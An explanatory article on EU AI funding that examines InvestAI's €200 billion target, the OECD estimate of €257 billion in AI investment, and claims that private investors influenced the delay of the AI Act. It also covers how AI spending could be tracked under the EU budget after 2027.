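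Researchers should be able to count AI funding independently as the Commission signs grants from the 2026 calls. The EU's research database, CORDIS, already sorts Horizon Europe projects by topic, using machine learning and human checks. Researchers could use it to compare AI funding before and after the promise, even without a label that covers all EU programmes.

### A comparison with €257 billion

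Warso also argues that the €1 billion is small. She cites an OECD estimate that organisations in the EU invested about €257 billion in AI in 2023. She excludes research and development, since the Apply AI Strategy is about using AI. That leaves about €224 billion, of which some €64 billion is public money.

On these figures, €1 billion is about 0.4% of the total and 1.6% of the public part. But Warso is comparing one set of EU calls with a whole year of spending across 27 countries. National governments do most of Europe's public spending, and investing €64 billion a year in AI would take about a third of the EU's own annual budget.

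The Commission is also spreading the €1 billion over more than one year, which makes its yearly share even smaller. And much of the money comes from Horizon Europe, a research programme, so it is inconsistent to remove research from only one side of the comparison.

The OECD figure is also an estimate. According to Warso and Keseru, the OECD took broad economic statistics from sources such as Eurostat and used patent and education data to estimate what share of the activity relates to AI. The result depends heavily on those estimated shares. The figure for 2023 is almost 13 times the EU's 2018 goal of €20 billion a year for all public and private AI investment, and part of that gap probably comes from a wider definition of AI investment.

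The comparison shows that EU grants are too small to raise AI use much by themselves, so they have to influence how companies and governments spend their own money. The comparison cannot show whether the grants are new. A better baseline for judging that is the roughly €1.5 billion a year that Horizon Europe was already spending on AI.

The Commission helped develop the OECD's method. If the Commission uses such a broad total for its planned AI investment target, the EU could meet the target through growth that would have happened without new policy.

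### What is in InvestAI's €200 billion

Whether private money would have come anyway matters most for InvestAI. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched it in February 2025, she welcomed a private pledge of €150 billion and said the EU could "top up" this sum by €50 billion.

| Part | Amount | Source | What was known by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | €150 billion over five years | Investors and companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative | No details of how they would distribute the money |
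| Public | €50 billion | EU programmes and probably member states | Financial structure unfinished; includes €20 billion for gigafactories |

The 2018 goal was €20 billion a year for a decade, which adds up to €200 billion, the same as InvestAI's target. Warso and Keseru call the target a tenfold increase, but that compares the full €200 billion with a single year of the 2018 goal. If InvestAI reached its target in five years, investment would average €40 billion a year, twice the yearly goal set in 2018.

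Warso thinks the Commission assembled the €50 billion public part from existing programmes, most likely with national contributions, although von der Leyen did not make this clear. Not all of it would be grants. The planned InvestAI Facility, meant to finance gigafactories, would rely largely on InvestEU, through which the EU budget guarantees part of the risk taken by public banks so that they can lend or invest more. The resulting loans can be much larger than the amount the EU sets aside to cover losses.

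The European Investment Bank Group's fund for growing technology companies shows how much larger such totals can be than the money committed. The group has committed €1.25 billion to the fund's second generation. It wants to raise €15 billion over the fund's lifetime and projects up to €80 billion in total investment, 64 times its own commitment. AI is only one of the sectors the fund supports.

The same investment could also count towards more than one target. The bank group's separate TechEU programme aims to mobilise €250 billion for technology, with AI among its priorities. A loan to an AI company might therefore appear in the totals for both TechEU and InvestAI.

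According to EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?*, the InvestAI facility had raised no private capital by mid-2026. EDRi puts the facility at €50 billion, while Warso and Keseru use the name for the €20 billion gigafactory part. In December 2025, the Commission and the European Investment Bank Group signed an agreement on financing gigafactories, but it set no amounts. EuroHPC was still collecting bids for gigafactories in early December 2026.

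The private pledge is even harder to trace. The American venture capital firm General Catalyst leads the AI Champions Initiative, which has more than 110 members, including ASML, Airbus and Siemens. By June 2026, when Warso and Keseru's report came out, neither the Commission nor the companies had published details of how they would distribute the money.

Warso suspects that much of the €150 billion was already coming to Europe. Venture capital funding for European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025. She suggests that investors had good reasons to invest there without InvestAI, because American AI companies had become expensive and Europe has plenty of skilled people.

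Her explanation is plausible, but funding would also have risen if the pledge had worked. The 2025 total was about €15 billion, half of the €30 billion a year that the pledge implies. That total includes investors who pledged nothing, and it may leave out data centres and other projects that members count towards the pledge. To settle the question, the members would have to publish a list of their investments and show which they had planned before February 2025.

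### Do investors now set the conditions?

Warso says investors also made their pledge conditional on simpler rules and a "competition-driven AI framework". Companies in the initiative called for a two-year pause in the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

The researcher Leevi Saari, whom Warso cites, sees this as part of a wider change. A government that pays for industrial policy can normally attach conditions to its money. But the EU has little money of its own to invest, so it relies on private finance. It also wants investors who will wait many years for a return and keep companies in Europe, while venture capital funds usually want to sell their stakes sooner. Few investors meet these needs, and those that do can threaten to stay away. Saari calls the result an "inversion of conditionality", in which private financiers may set conditions for the state.

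Saari studied 110 European AI start-ups and their 826 funders. Only 50 of these funders had backed three or more of the companies. Investors from outside the EU and its close partners, such as Norway and Switzerland, accounted for just over half of the connections in the network, and American investors for a third.

Saari also found an important role for "patriotic billionaires", who say they want to strengthen technology in their own country or in Europe, such as the French telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel and Dieter Schwarz, the German owner of Lidl. Both also have cloud companies. Niel's company, Scaleway, leads a French gigafactory consortium, so an investor the EU needs may also become its supplier.

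The order of events fits Saari's argument. After the pledge, chief executives discussed a "drastically simplified" set of AI rules with von der Leyen and national leaders, and companies called for a delay to the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the delay became law in July 2026.

But the Commission had other reasons for the delay, such as the late technical standards. Former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi had criticised the burden of EU rules in an influential 2024 report, before the pledge. The Commission might have proposed the same delay without pressure from investors.

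The companies also got less than they wanted. The law postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, but the obligations for general-purpose models had already started to apply. The final law added the ban on sexual images.

Public bodies still set conditions too. Under the Digital Europe work programme, the European Commission can restrict the participation of foreign-controlled organisations for security reasons, and it can suspend or reduce funding if a project breaks the rules. A gigafactory consortium must have a leader under European control. Deutsche Telekom's complaint about the gigafactory tender shows that investors do not always get the terms they want. If EuroHPC received too few bids and then changed the terms to suit investors, that would be much stronger evidence for Saari's argument.

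Saari's data cannot show how much influence investors have on laws. The network shows who invests alongside whom, but not the size of each investment or what investors asked politicians to do. Saari describes the work as exploratory and writes mostly about potential power.

Warso's two criticisms are also in tension. If the €150 billion would have come anyway, investors had little to threaten the EU with. Both criticisms can be right only if the Commission took the threat more seriously than it needed to, or wanted simpler rules itself and welcomed the investors' support. Warso suggests the second when she writes that the Commission used the investors to strengthen its case for deregulation. There is good evidence that the pledge gave investors access to political leaders, but weaker evidence that it changed the law.

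### The budget after 2027

The EU's next seven-year budget could provide new money in the strictest sense, because it could raise the EU's total spending. The Commission has proposed almost €2 trillion, over 60% more than the current budget before adjusting for inflation, but that sum would also have to fund everything else the EU does.

For AI, the European Commission points to a proposed European Competitiveness Fund, which would support the development of advanced models and AI agents. The €4 billion that the EU hopes to spend on the second phase of the gigafactories also depends on this budget.

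A larger EU budget would not necessarily mean more AI investment in Europe. Much of the EU's money comes from national contributions, and a government paying more to the EU could cut its own AI programme. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need figures for EU and national AI spending before 2028. The Commission could make later comparisons easier by labelling AI projects consistently from the first calls under the new budget.

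National governments have had a negotiating text with figures since June 2026, and EU leaders wanted a deal by the end of the year. Companies and researchers would wait longer for money. If the Commission opened a call in January 2028, gave applicants three months to bid, and took its usual nine months to assess bids and sign grants, it would finish in early 2029.
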